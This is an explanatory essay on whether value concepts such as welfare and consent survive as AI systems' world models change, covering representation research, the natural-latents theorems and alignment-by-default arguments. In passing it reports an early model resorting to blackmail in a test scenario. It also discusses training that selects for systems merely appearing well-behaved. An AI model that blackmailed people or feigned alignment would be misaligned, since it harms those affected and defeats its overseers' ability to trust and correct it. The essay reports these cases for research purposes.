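# Are human value concepts natural joints that prediction-driven learning preserves?

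## What is being asked, and why does it matter where a value concept's boundary falls?

Large language models, and most of the AI systems that companies build on them, get the bulk of their knowledge from predictive learning. The system predicts what comes next in its training data, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings to make later predictions slightly better. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment in text. If sorting things into dogs and cats, or loans and gifts, improves the predictions, training tends to produce internal machinery that does the sorting, even though no one gives the system a list of concepts.

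Human text is also full of value concepts, such as welfare and consent. A developer who wants a system to protect people's welfare depends on what the system's version of that concept covers, and that version can change as the system keeps learning. If welfare marks a division in the world that every good forecaster needs, further learning should preserve it. But if people draw the boundary for reasons that don't help with prediction, further learning may replace the concept with a similar one that is easier to learn.

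A slightly wrong boundary does little damage in ordinary cases, since almost any sensible concept of welfare counts a broken leg as bad. It becomes a problem when a system is capable enough to bring about situations that nobody has seen before. Stuart Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to new situations, argued in episode 18 of the AXRP podcast (2022) that nobody has rigorously defined a flourishing world across the futures an AI could produce, so a great deal depends on how the concept extends.

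### How a network holds a concept

A system's world model is its internal picture of how things are and what follows from what. The 2025 paper *General agents contain world models* gives a mathematical argument that competent agents need one. It shows that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover how the environment works from the agent's choices alone, so the agent must have learned this in some form. The agent's goals then have to refer to something in its world model. According to the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, even a machine whose only goal is more paperclips needs a world model with paperclips in it.

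Inside a neural network the picture consists of numbers. At any moment a layer of the network holds a long list of them, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form: if the concepts C₁ to Cₙ are in play, each has its own vector cᵢ, and the layer's activity is the sum

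h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Researchers can therefore train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from h whether a concept is present, and steer the network by adding a concept's vector to h and watching what changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions to the hypothesis, such as the days of the week, which networks store on a circle. It concludes that the claim that a network represents a concept linearly is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and set of test data.

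A value feature is the internal representation through which a value concept influences what a system prefers or does. The clearest worked example so far concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expected a model trained to predict text to learn emotion concepts, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a model that misses the frustration will get the next sentence wrong. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over those stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

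The team then offered the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These are stated preferences between two lines of text, which are very different from plans. But Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, also describes effects on behavior. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a test scenario, and steering toward "desperate" raised that rate. Directions learned by predicting text can evidently affect what a system does.

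### Values and world model that change together

Older papers predicted that revising an agent's world model would cause problems. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that has a goal defined in terms of atoms and then adopts a quantum model of physics. The new model may contain no atoms, in which case the goal refers to nothing. Designers could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which no revision changes, but the paper argues that this is unsatisfactory because they care about what happens to the world and only incidentally about what the agent's sensors register.

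Gradualists think this story gets learning wrong. Quintin Pope described the alternative on AXRP (2023). He is a proponent of shard theory, which compares AI training with the way people acquire values over a lifetime. In his account, prediction supplies most of a system's cognition, and a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) directs it. The system's values grow out of the same concepts as its world model, inside the same network, so it never has to fit a finished set of goals to an unfamiliar physics. People seem to work like this. A student who learns quantum mechanics still cares about her friends and still thinks of them as people.

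Some evidence suggests that networks rework their concepts gradually. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared snapshots of a small language model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion word fragments of training text. Features that began as detectors for single words became detectors for whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and kept changing after the model's accuracy had levelled off. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model of computer code, where the neurons that produce a behaviour keep changing while the behaviour itself settles. Neither result concerns values. However, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work in which probes could read concepts related to trustworthiness early in training, so those concepts could still change during the long training that follows.

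However, a feature can shift in small steps, each of which improves forecasting, and still end up picking out a class of cases that nobody intended. In an example Armstrong gave on AXRP, an AI gets more reward for pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" than for pictures of unsmiling people labelled "sad". Expression and label always agree, so the AI has no need to tell them apart. Once it learns to edit the text, its world model contains expression and label as separate features, and either could be a smooth continuation of the old goal. Armstrong agrees with the gradualists that goals which change along with the world model would solve part of the problem, but he expects that designers will have to make this happen deliberately.

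Suppose the manager of a care home judges whether residents are doing well by their appetite and mood. Then she learns about silent infections, and reclassifies a cheerful woman with a bad blood test from "well" to "unwell". This is benign drift, because her concept has changed but still picks out what the families meant when they asked her to look after their parents. Suppose instead that she notices how closely complaints track everything else she measures, and comes to judge residents by how little they complain. A heavily sedated man now counts as doing very well. This is harmful drift, because her concept now picks out a different class of cases. "Rarely complains" is a proxy concept, one that agrees with the intended concept in most of the cases she has seen but differs in others. Both changes could make her better at predicting next month's inspection report.

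The distinction assumes that what people meant is definite enough to check against, but sometimes it is not. Armstrong points out that the old idea of temperature has two descendants, the physicist's quantity and the felt sense of hot and cold. Reference magnetism, the philosophical thesis that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough, would even count some slides as corrections.

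### Joints and gerrymanders

A natural joint is a division that exists in the subject matter, so that members of a class have much in common besides their label. In the standard example, anyone who learns that a lump is gold can infer its density, melting point and behavior in acid. A gerrymandered concept has a boundary that follows no such division, and people have to specify it case by case, like the boundary of an electoral district a party has drawn around its own voters.

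The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the most famous example of a gerrymandered concept in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first observed after t.

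Goodman argued that whether a concept's definition mentions a date depends on which concepts one starts with. Grue's definition mentions one when it is written in terms of green and blue. But a speaker who grew up with grue and "bleen" (blue if observed before t, otherwise green) would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, otherwise bleen", and would find green the odd one. The form of a definition therefore does not reveal which concept is the joint. Predictive success does not reveal it before t either, because a learner that used grue would make exactly the same forecasts until then as a learner that used green. If training ends up with green, something other than the data so far has determined that result.

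Value concepts are open to the same problem, though their rivals are more ordinary. Consent covers a signature that an adult gives freely, but not the same signature from someone who was drunk, deceived, or fourteen years old. The rival concept "said yes" agrees with consent in the great majority of recorded cases. The dispute is over whether the exclusions have something in common that a learner could find, or are a list that people maintain for their own purposes.

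### What "natural" can mean

People who call a concept natural may mean any of three things. The concept may be basic to the structure of the world, as charge is. It may be useful for prediction. Or it may be simple for a particular learner, given that learner's equipment and data.

A concept can be useful for prediction without being fundamental. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description of its atoms would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful of numbers describing its shape and rotation are enough to predict how it will affect the rest of the car. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of learners in the same world converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, relies on this kind of usefulness, and the theory of natural latents tries to make it mathematically exact. *Will AGI Learn Alien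 Concepts?* gives two further examples. The chess pawn is not a fundamental part of the universe, but anyone predicting chess games needs the concept. Quantum mechanics is more fundamental than classical mechanics, but using it to work out where a cannonball will land would take an impractical amount of computation.

The description that is simple for a learner can also differ from the one that is useful. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned from records of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. When researchers trained probes to read from the network which squares held black discs and which held white, the probes were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead read which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. The two descriptions carry the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it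 is can translate one into the other. People looking at a board see colours, but the network, which had to forecast the next move for whichever side was playing, represented the discs as "mine" and "yours".

So consent might be absent from fundamental physics, useful for predicting quarrels and lawsuits, and still awkward for a learner that already has the concept "said yes". A precise boundary also doesn't prevent a concept from being confused with related ones. Logical validity is as exactly defined as any concept, yet *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds that models confuse it with whether the conclusion sounds believable.

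### A joint, a representation, a goal

Much of the optimism about value concepts, and a fair amount of the pessimism, comes from treating three questions as one: whether the concept is a natural joint, whether a predictor represents it, and whether the system's goals are defined in terms of that representation.

Whether a concept is a natural joint is a separate question from whether a learner will represent it. Snow is a respectable joint, but a learner whose data contain no snow will not represent it. A language model will represent star signs because it has to predict text about them, even though the zodiac corresponds to no division in human character. This second case matters a good deal for values, because modeling how people use "consent" helps a system predict human text even if the concept is entirely gerrymandered. Finding the concept inside a language model is therefore weak evidence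 that it is a joint.

Forming a goal around a concept is a separate problem from learning the concept. AISafety.info notes that even if the right abstractions exist in simple form inside an AI, someone still has to locate them and form a goal from them. Shard theorists have described in detail how designers could reward a robot for approaching diamonds until it values diamonds. Diamond is about as good a joint as one could ask for, and the story assumes that the robot has already learned the concept by prediction. One objection, in the discussion *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, is that without great care the robot would acquire goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. A defender replies that such goals might form alongside the intended one and that fairly simple changes to the training would plausibly fix the problem,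 but concedes that this is a main way for the story to fail. Neither side thinks that the robot's understanding of what a diamond is settles which goals it will form.

Anthropic's account of the emotion vectors shows the same gap in a real model. The vectors came from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training, which shaped the model into an assistant, made the "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" vector less active. The model already had the concepts, but the later training settled what role they would play. Similarly, a competent swindler needs to understand consent very well, and uses that understanding to get a signature without it. So even if value concepts are natural joints and a model represents them, whether it pursues those values remains an open question.

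## When does good prediction guarantee that a concept carries over to a new world model?

A developer who relies on a system's concept of welfare can't count on good prediction alone to preserve it when the system finds a better way to explain its data, because two models can make identical forecasts with different hidden variables. Psychologists know this problem from factor analysis, which explains a table of test scores by a few hidden traits. One psychologist might explain school marks by verbal ability and numerical ability, and another by overall ability and a leaning toward words over numbers. Both accounts predict the same marks, because each pair of traits can be computed from the other. Yet verbal ability matches no single trait in the second account. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) uses the factor model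 as a minimal stand-in for deep generative networks to study this indeterminacy.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that its concept survives in another agent's model, without knowing what that model looks like. They prove that this is guaranteed if and only if the concept meets two conditions.

### Two agents who make the same predictions

Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Take two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, which might be a care-home resident's records for March and for April. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible pair of records:

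P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ],

where Mᴬ and Mᴮ are their models. They can disagree about everything else. Bob could be a later version of Alice who has learned a great deal of medicine, provided that none of it changed the forecasts for these particular records.

Each of them explains the link between March and April by a hidden variable, or latent, written Λ. Alice's latent might be the resident's state of health, while Bob's might be a list of chemical concentrations. Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to explain the whole link, a condition they call mediation:

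P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

If Λ is already known, the March records don't improve a forecast of April's. Rolls of a die with an unknown bias work the same way. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they provide evidence about the bias, so they wouldn't help someone who already knew it.

The other condition is redundancy, which requires each part of the data to settle the latent by itself:

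H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

H(Λ | X₁) is the entropy of Λ given X₁, which is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The allowed error ε is zero in the exact case. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because almost any small patch of the bicycle reveals it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. The complete March records mediate between March and April, since someone who has them can learn nothing more about March from April's records, but they include many details that April doesn't share. A constant, such as the number 7, is perfectly redundant but carries no information about either month. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions, so it contains what the parts have in common and leaves out the rest.

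### The two theorems

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Suppose also that another variable, Λ′, is redundant, meaning that one can compute it from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Given Λ, anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂, so Λ′ is independent of itself. This is possible only if Λ′ is constant given Λ, so Λ determines Λ′.

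The argument tolerates small failures of both conditions. If ε_med is the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Λ fails to explain, in bits, and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, because it contains every other one. Any two natural latents over the same data must then carry the same information. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from Bob's, however strange his is, as long as Bob's latent explains the link between the same two parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell also apply this to science. If a theorist's concepts are natural latents over some well-predicted phenomena, the theorist can expect to find them inside any successor theory that predicts those phenomena equally well and explains how they are related.

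The other theorem is that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. Alice doesn't know Bob's latent, and he might use X₁, which is a legitimate mediator. For the guarantee to hold, her latent must therefore be computable from X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so her latent must be computable from X₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise, as a reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, her latent could be a constant, which can be computed from anything.

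The first theorem matters more for value concepts because it assumes less about the person's concept. That concept only has to be readable from each of two bodies of evidence. The AI's latents have to explain everything the two bodies of evidence share, but the person's concept doesn't.

The second theorem holds even if Bob has no concepts at all, just a complete copy of the March records. Alice's concept is then "in" Bob's model only in the sense that one can work it out from the copy. Wentworth and Lorell still expect real systems to form natural latents as internal variables. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track whatever many of them reveal. They offer this as intuition, and the theorems don't establish it.

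### A gas and two thousand coin flips

The main example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, divided into chunks that are small but still contain a huge number of molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate, so temperature is redundant. The molecules in different chunks collide chaotically, so once we know the temperature, the exact motions in one chunk give no further information about those in another, provided the chunks are not too close together. Temperature is therefore also a mediator, and a physicist with a different theory of matter who predicts the chunks equally well must have a variable from which we can recover the temperature.

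For an exact natural latent to exist, some feature of X₁ must always equal some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that common value. In the gas example, the common value is the temperature estimate.

The coin example quantifies the approximation. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, compared with one bit for someone who has seen neither batch.

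A rough check gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are substantially uncertain only when the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. The theorem therefore gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, on the uncertainty about the median that remains once the bias is known. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

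Grouping the flips into two batches matters because a single flip is poor evidence about the bias and because the proven error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two blocks of 500.

### A resident's condition

Human concepts are rarely as well behaved as temperature. Suppose that a resident's condition is either good or bad, with equal odds, so that someone with no evidence has one bit of uncertainty about it. A single sign, such as appetite, points the wrong way 10% of the time. Someone who has seen it is left with

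−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

or almost half of the original uncertainty. Across single signs, the condition is nowhere near redundant.

Now take eleven signs that err independently of each other, and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least six signs err together, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ (for k from 6 to 11) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. That leaves at most 0.004 bits of uncertainty. So let X₁ be one batch of eleven signs and X₂ another. The condition accounts for all the agreement between the batches, which makes ε_med zero, and ε_red is at most 0.004. If Bob makes the same predictions about the signs, and has some latent that explains why the batches agree, that latent fixes the condition to within 0.008 bits. Someone who guessed the condition from Bob's latent would be wrong at most about four times in a thousand, even if Bob thinks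 entirely in terms of chemistry.

All this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one resident in five, whether well or not, is eager to please the staff and puts on a good appearance. Each sign now indicates, with the same 10% error, whether the resident "seems well", meaning that they are well or eager to please.

A resident's actual condition no longer explains why the signs agree. Among unwell residents, a hearty breakfast still predicts a smile at lunch, because both suggest a wish to please. "Seems well" explains the agreement, and either batch of signs determines it to within 0.004 bits, so it is now the natural latent.

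Of every ten residents, the five who are well seem well, and so does one of the five who aren't. One in six of those who seem well is therefore in bad condition. Knowing for certain whether a resident seems well still leaves an average of 0.39 bits of uncertainty about whether they are well, and more signs of the same kind would not reduce it. The theorem still applies, but it now guarantees only that Bob has a latent containing the proxy concept, "seems well". Nothing ensures that he can distinguish a contented resident from one who is just being obliging, and being able to do so would not improve his forecasts of the signs.

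Better data can restore the guarantee. Suppose each batch also includes eleven blood tests, which err independently 10% of the time and which a resident can't influence by being agreeable. Each batch then determines the condition to within 0.004 bits again. The condition still isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't explain why smiles are correlated among unwell residents. But it is redundant, and every mediator determines any redundant variable, so the guarantee of 0.008 bits holds again.

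The content of the evidence therefore matters at least as much as its quantity. One participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents* suggested that people could use the theorem to read a quantity they care about out of an AI's latent, but noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is more general and allows for several hidden causes at once. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) compares the two theories. In condensation, each latent carries a label for the set of observations it influences. In the summary's example, 36 points form four clusters arranged in two groups, and a good model has one variable for each cluster's centre and others for the groups. Condensation's agreement theorem includes the one for natural latents as a special case. The theory looks like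 the right tool for the residents, since a wish to please affects smiles and not blood tests. But the exact version of the theorem requires that each latent can be identified from any one of the observations it influences. You can't tell from a smile whether good health or good manners produced it, so the exact guarantee doesn't cover this case.

### How much noise costs

Exact natural latents almost never exist in noisy data. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) starts with a random bit and a perfect copy of it. Two people, one with the bit and the other with the copy, can write down the same value with certainty. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two variables still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the two people can no longer be certain of agreeing on any informative quantity.

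The same post analyzes a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. A resident's condition and a single sign are related in the same way. No informative variable can be computed with certainty from either bit alone, so the information they share in that strict sense is 0 bits. Their mutual information is 0.531 bits, and the simplest variable that fully explains their correlation must carry 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if these three quantities are equal.

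So the useful theory is a theory of approximation, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how good the approximation can be. It measures redundancy a little differently, by what one part of the data would still add about the latent for someone who has seen the other part. For any latent and any two parts,

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ),

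where I is the information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. The left side is the total redundancy error. The right side grows if the latent contains more than the two parts share, or if it leaves some of their agreement unexplained. For data that follow a bell curve, one can calculate the best possible compromise. If the latent must explain all the agreement, its error on each side rises toward half a bit as the two parts become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. If it may leave a little agreement unexplained, the best balance is about a fifth of a bit for each kind of error.

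Half a bit is close to the 0.47 bits that one bad sign leaves open, but the two figures mean different things. The same half bit appears in the post's example of a biased die. Someone who has seen one long run of rolls and then sees another of the same length halves the variance of their estimate, a gain of half a bit however long the runs are. In practice, they go from knowing the bias to within 3% to knowing it to within about 2%. Half a bit affects only the precision of an estimate when the quantity is on a scale, but it could mean a great many wrong verdicts when the question is whether someone is well, yes or no.

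The die's exact bias can't be computed from either run, so it satisfies redundancy only in this looser sense, which researchers call stochastic, but the 2025 theorems need the stricter, deterministic sense. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. Two other researchers found a fatal flaw in one step of the proof, as Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*.

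In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, which shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. AI models helped write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Contributors soon reduced the multiplier to 96. With the original multiplier, a stochastic error of 0.001 bits gives a bound of 1.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. With 96, the bound is just under 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true multiplier is around 2.

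### When the predictions are only nearly the same

The theorems tolerate error in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly about X₁ and X₂. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell had already shown why this assumption is hard to relax. In their example, a million-bit message goes into a channel and a million bits come out. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion.

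Alice's and Bob's probability distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, since that much evidence would convert one of them to the other's view. But their concepts differ by a million bits, because Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty. Bob's is empty because the input and output have nothing in common in his model.

In the discussion of the post, several people argued that Alice and Bob don't come close to agreeing. If the message goes in, Alice expects to see it come out and Bob expects noise, so the measure of distance may be at fault. One person added that a small amount of evidence should be able to overturn a concept, as a single clever experiment sometimes does in science. This seems right about the example, but it doesn't supply the missing theorem. The post gives a partial repair for one way of constructing natural latents, but its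 bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

The gap matters because AI systems are useful largely where they predict better than people do. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a reader hoped that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than humanity at modelling some part of reality, an approximate map between the two sets of concepts would have to exist for that part. The reply was that the theorems are not always robust to such differences, although a variant built on Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, is more robust. The theorem therefore guarantees that concepts carry over when learning leaves the forecasts for the relevant data unchanged. Ordinary learning improves those forecasts, and the current guarantees for that case are partial.

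### Which objections the 2025 paper answers

Critics of Wentworth's earlier results published a list of gaps in 2023. One was that the theorems described infinite limits, such as the information that still matters at an unlimited distance, while the abstractions people use apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 paper largely answers this objection because its results need no limit and its error bounds give definite numbers, as with Carol's coins. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, describes the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously".

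The critics also complained that some central claims had only informal proof sketches. The 2025 paper now gives full proofs of the claims about minimal latents. It doesn't prove the larger claims on the critics' list, such as that the world's shared information is small enough to summarise or that most minds will use the same summaries. It reports no new experiments and instead cites other people's evidence that neural networks converge.

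One objection that remains open is that whether data has a natural latent can depend on the variables used to describe it. Suppose a resident's mood scores for March and April tend to be both high or both low, so that mood looks like a natural latent. The same data can be stored, without loss, as the two-month average and the change from March to April. But the change may carry no information about the average, and then the new variables share nothing for a latent to explain. The critics' example was two particles, which can be described by their two positions or by their centre of mass and separation.

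Wentworth answered that the world comes already divided, because physical influence is local and no ordinary sense organ blends distant patches of space. The critics doubted that this argument rules out descriptions as common as the centre of mass. The 2025 paper doesn't settle the matter, since it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data.

Locality is a decent way to choose the parts for gases and gears, but it is less clear what the natural parts would be for evidence about people. In the residents example, putting all the blood tests in X₁ and all the smiles in X₂ would weaken the guarantee for the condition from 0.008 bits to about 0.4 bits, even though the data are the same.

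The most relevant objection for AI is that Bob's model could contain Alice's concept in a form too hard to decode to be useful. The 2025 theorems don't rule this out, because information theory measures whether one variable determines another, not how hard it is to compute one from the other. For example, a well-encrypted diary determines the original text, but a reader without the key can't recover it.

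Results of a different kind do address encoding. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that hidden concepts z₁ to z_ℓ generate text, and derives what a next-word predictor's internal activity f(x) looks like after it has read a context x:

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b.

Here A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector, so the activity is a linear function of how probable each value of each concept is, given the context. This holds only if the possible next words are varied enough and the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. The second requirement resembles redundancy. A passage with eleven independent signs of someone's condition would nearly meet it, but a passage with one would not. The derivation also assumes that these concepts generate the text, which is the point in dispute for a value concept. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one of the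 pair discouraged applying the natural-latents theorems directly to language models, writing that anyone who tries this is probably deeply confused about both natural abstractions and language.

Even an easily readable translation doesn't determine Bob's goals. The blood tests could give him a model from which anyone can read the residents' true condition, and he could still value "seems well" because that earned approval during training.

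## Is it human values that are natural, or the things people value?

People who discuss AI alignment often say that human values are a natural abstraction, but they use the phrase for at least three different claims. LessWrong, the forum that hosts most of this debate, describes the natural abstraction hypothesis on its reference page *Natural Abstraction* (2022). Under the hypothesis, the information that matters far away from a system is, for most systems, much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. In a set of slides, Wentworth applies the hypothesis to "most human concepts", so value concepts could be exceptions.

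The boldest of the three claims is that any capable mind, anywhere, would form the concept of human values. A more modest claim is that the things people care about, such as food, friendship and liberty, are natural abstractions, however people rank them. The third is that anyone who has to predict human beings needs a model of what they value.

A participant in one forum discussion used two shapes to distinguish the boldest claim from the one about predictors. Most civilizations would have the concept of a sphere, but hardly any aliens would think of the exact shape of a human body on their own. Aliens who dealt with people every day, however, would soon have a mental shorthand for it. The participant thought human values are like the body's shape. Even then, human minds are messy, so there may be several valid answers to what a particular person values, and there are several ways to combine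 the answers for many people.

If the concept of human values were like the concept of a sphere, a system that lost it during learning would probably learn it again, because it would be useful for understanding every part of the world. A system keeps a concept like the shape of the human body only while it has to deal with people.

### Would any mind form the concept?

Some people defend the boldest claim as a claim about goodness. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, held a strong form of it when he was younger. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls that he wasn't worried about AI because he believed in a "natural attractor in mind-space", a kind of mind that values something like sophistication. He later retracted those comments and came to see AlphaZero, a superhuman board-game program, as strong evidence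 that strategic ability can exist without moral ability.

Recent language models have moved him partway back toward his earlier view. In a 2026 *Dialogue* on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, he still holds that a system can have one ability without the other. But he now thinks the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning basically all human concepts and "correcting" them into something more coherent. He thinks this makes alignment much easier than he had expected. The opposing view in the dialogue is that nobody has yet discovered a natural abstraction of what it means to be good.

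Dalrymple's evidence comes from systems that learned from human text, so it is weak evidence about minds in general. It also doesn't show whether the corrections are benign or are harmful drift. Goodness may also be the wrong concept to look for if the aim is to protect what people value. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that human values and goodness don't match, based on how people use the words and where the concepts come from.

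Agreement between minds may also reflect what those minds have in common. Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that different systems converge on a concept almost entirely because the systems are similar. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a middle position, using an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. But that body needs a spine, and squid, which also hunt in the sea but have no spine, look nothing like sharks.

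The same post describes image classifiers that label ordinary photographs of apples as people would, but confidently label them as toasters after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers reduced the problem by making classifiers give consistent answers at several resolutions. The changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. To get an elephant classified as a dinosaur, for example, an attacker had to colour it green and add spikes. So classifiers could learn a human-like concept of an elephant from the data, but only with the right constraint.

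If AI systems' concept of goodness is like the first classifier's concept of an apple, it could match ours in every ordinary case and then fail once a powerful system tries to produce as much goodness as possible. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open whether their concept is like this. One commenter guesses that different kinds of agents would not robustly converge on the concept "good". Another points out that human moral instincts look like adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so intelligent social insects might not share our idea of good. A third replies that instincts differ from concepts, since people are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists but understand both ideas. That reply seems correct, but it only shows that a mind can have a moral concept without the matching motive, not that every mind would form the concept.

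### The argument from trees

Wentworth made the best-known case that human values themselves are natural in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts with a model that simulates every molecule in some human bodies. The model contains everything there is to know about those people's values, in the sense that it can predict whatever they do. But to make an AI pursue those values, someone would still have to specify which patterns of molecules they are. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone doesn't provide this specification, which he calls the embedding.

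A molecular model of a forest has the same problem, because it contains trees but has no variable for "tree". Yet neural networks that learn by prediction have a simple embedding of trees, such as one neuron or one direction in the network's activity. Researchers find this across various architectures and datasets, so the details of one network cannot explain it.

Wentworth argues that "tree" summarizes whatever matters at a distance about a particular heap of molecules. A molecule's exact position in the trunk has effects outside the tree, but the random motion of the air drowns them out before they reach an observer. A perfect simulation can track every detail, but real systems have limited capacity, so they need summaries.

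Wentworth argues that human values can form a natural unit even though evolution built them out of haphazard rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Evolution built trees in the same haphazard way, he says, and "tree" is still a natural concept because it leaves out most of the messy detail. He thinks "human" is natural for the same reason. Values are then a property of humans, as a branching pattern is a property of a tree, and he expects the information in the concept "human" to divide roughly into components, one of which is values.

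He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Assuming they do, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training would attach a system's goals to that embedding. The hope is that a system learning from human feedback would reuse its existing model of human values because this is easier than modelling how people produce the feedback. This works only if the feedback is neither too good nor too bad.

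Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, and Wentworth's overall figure was about 10%. He halved it for the long term because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody could be sure it was aligned. The main failure he expected was that developers would try various training methods and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which would select for systems that are good at appearing well-behaved.

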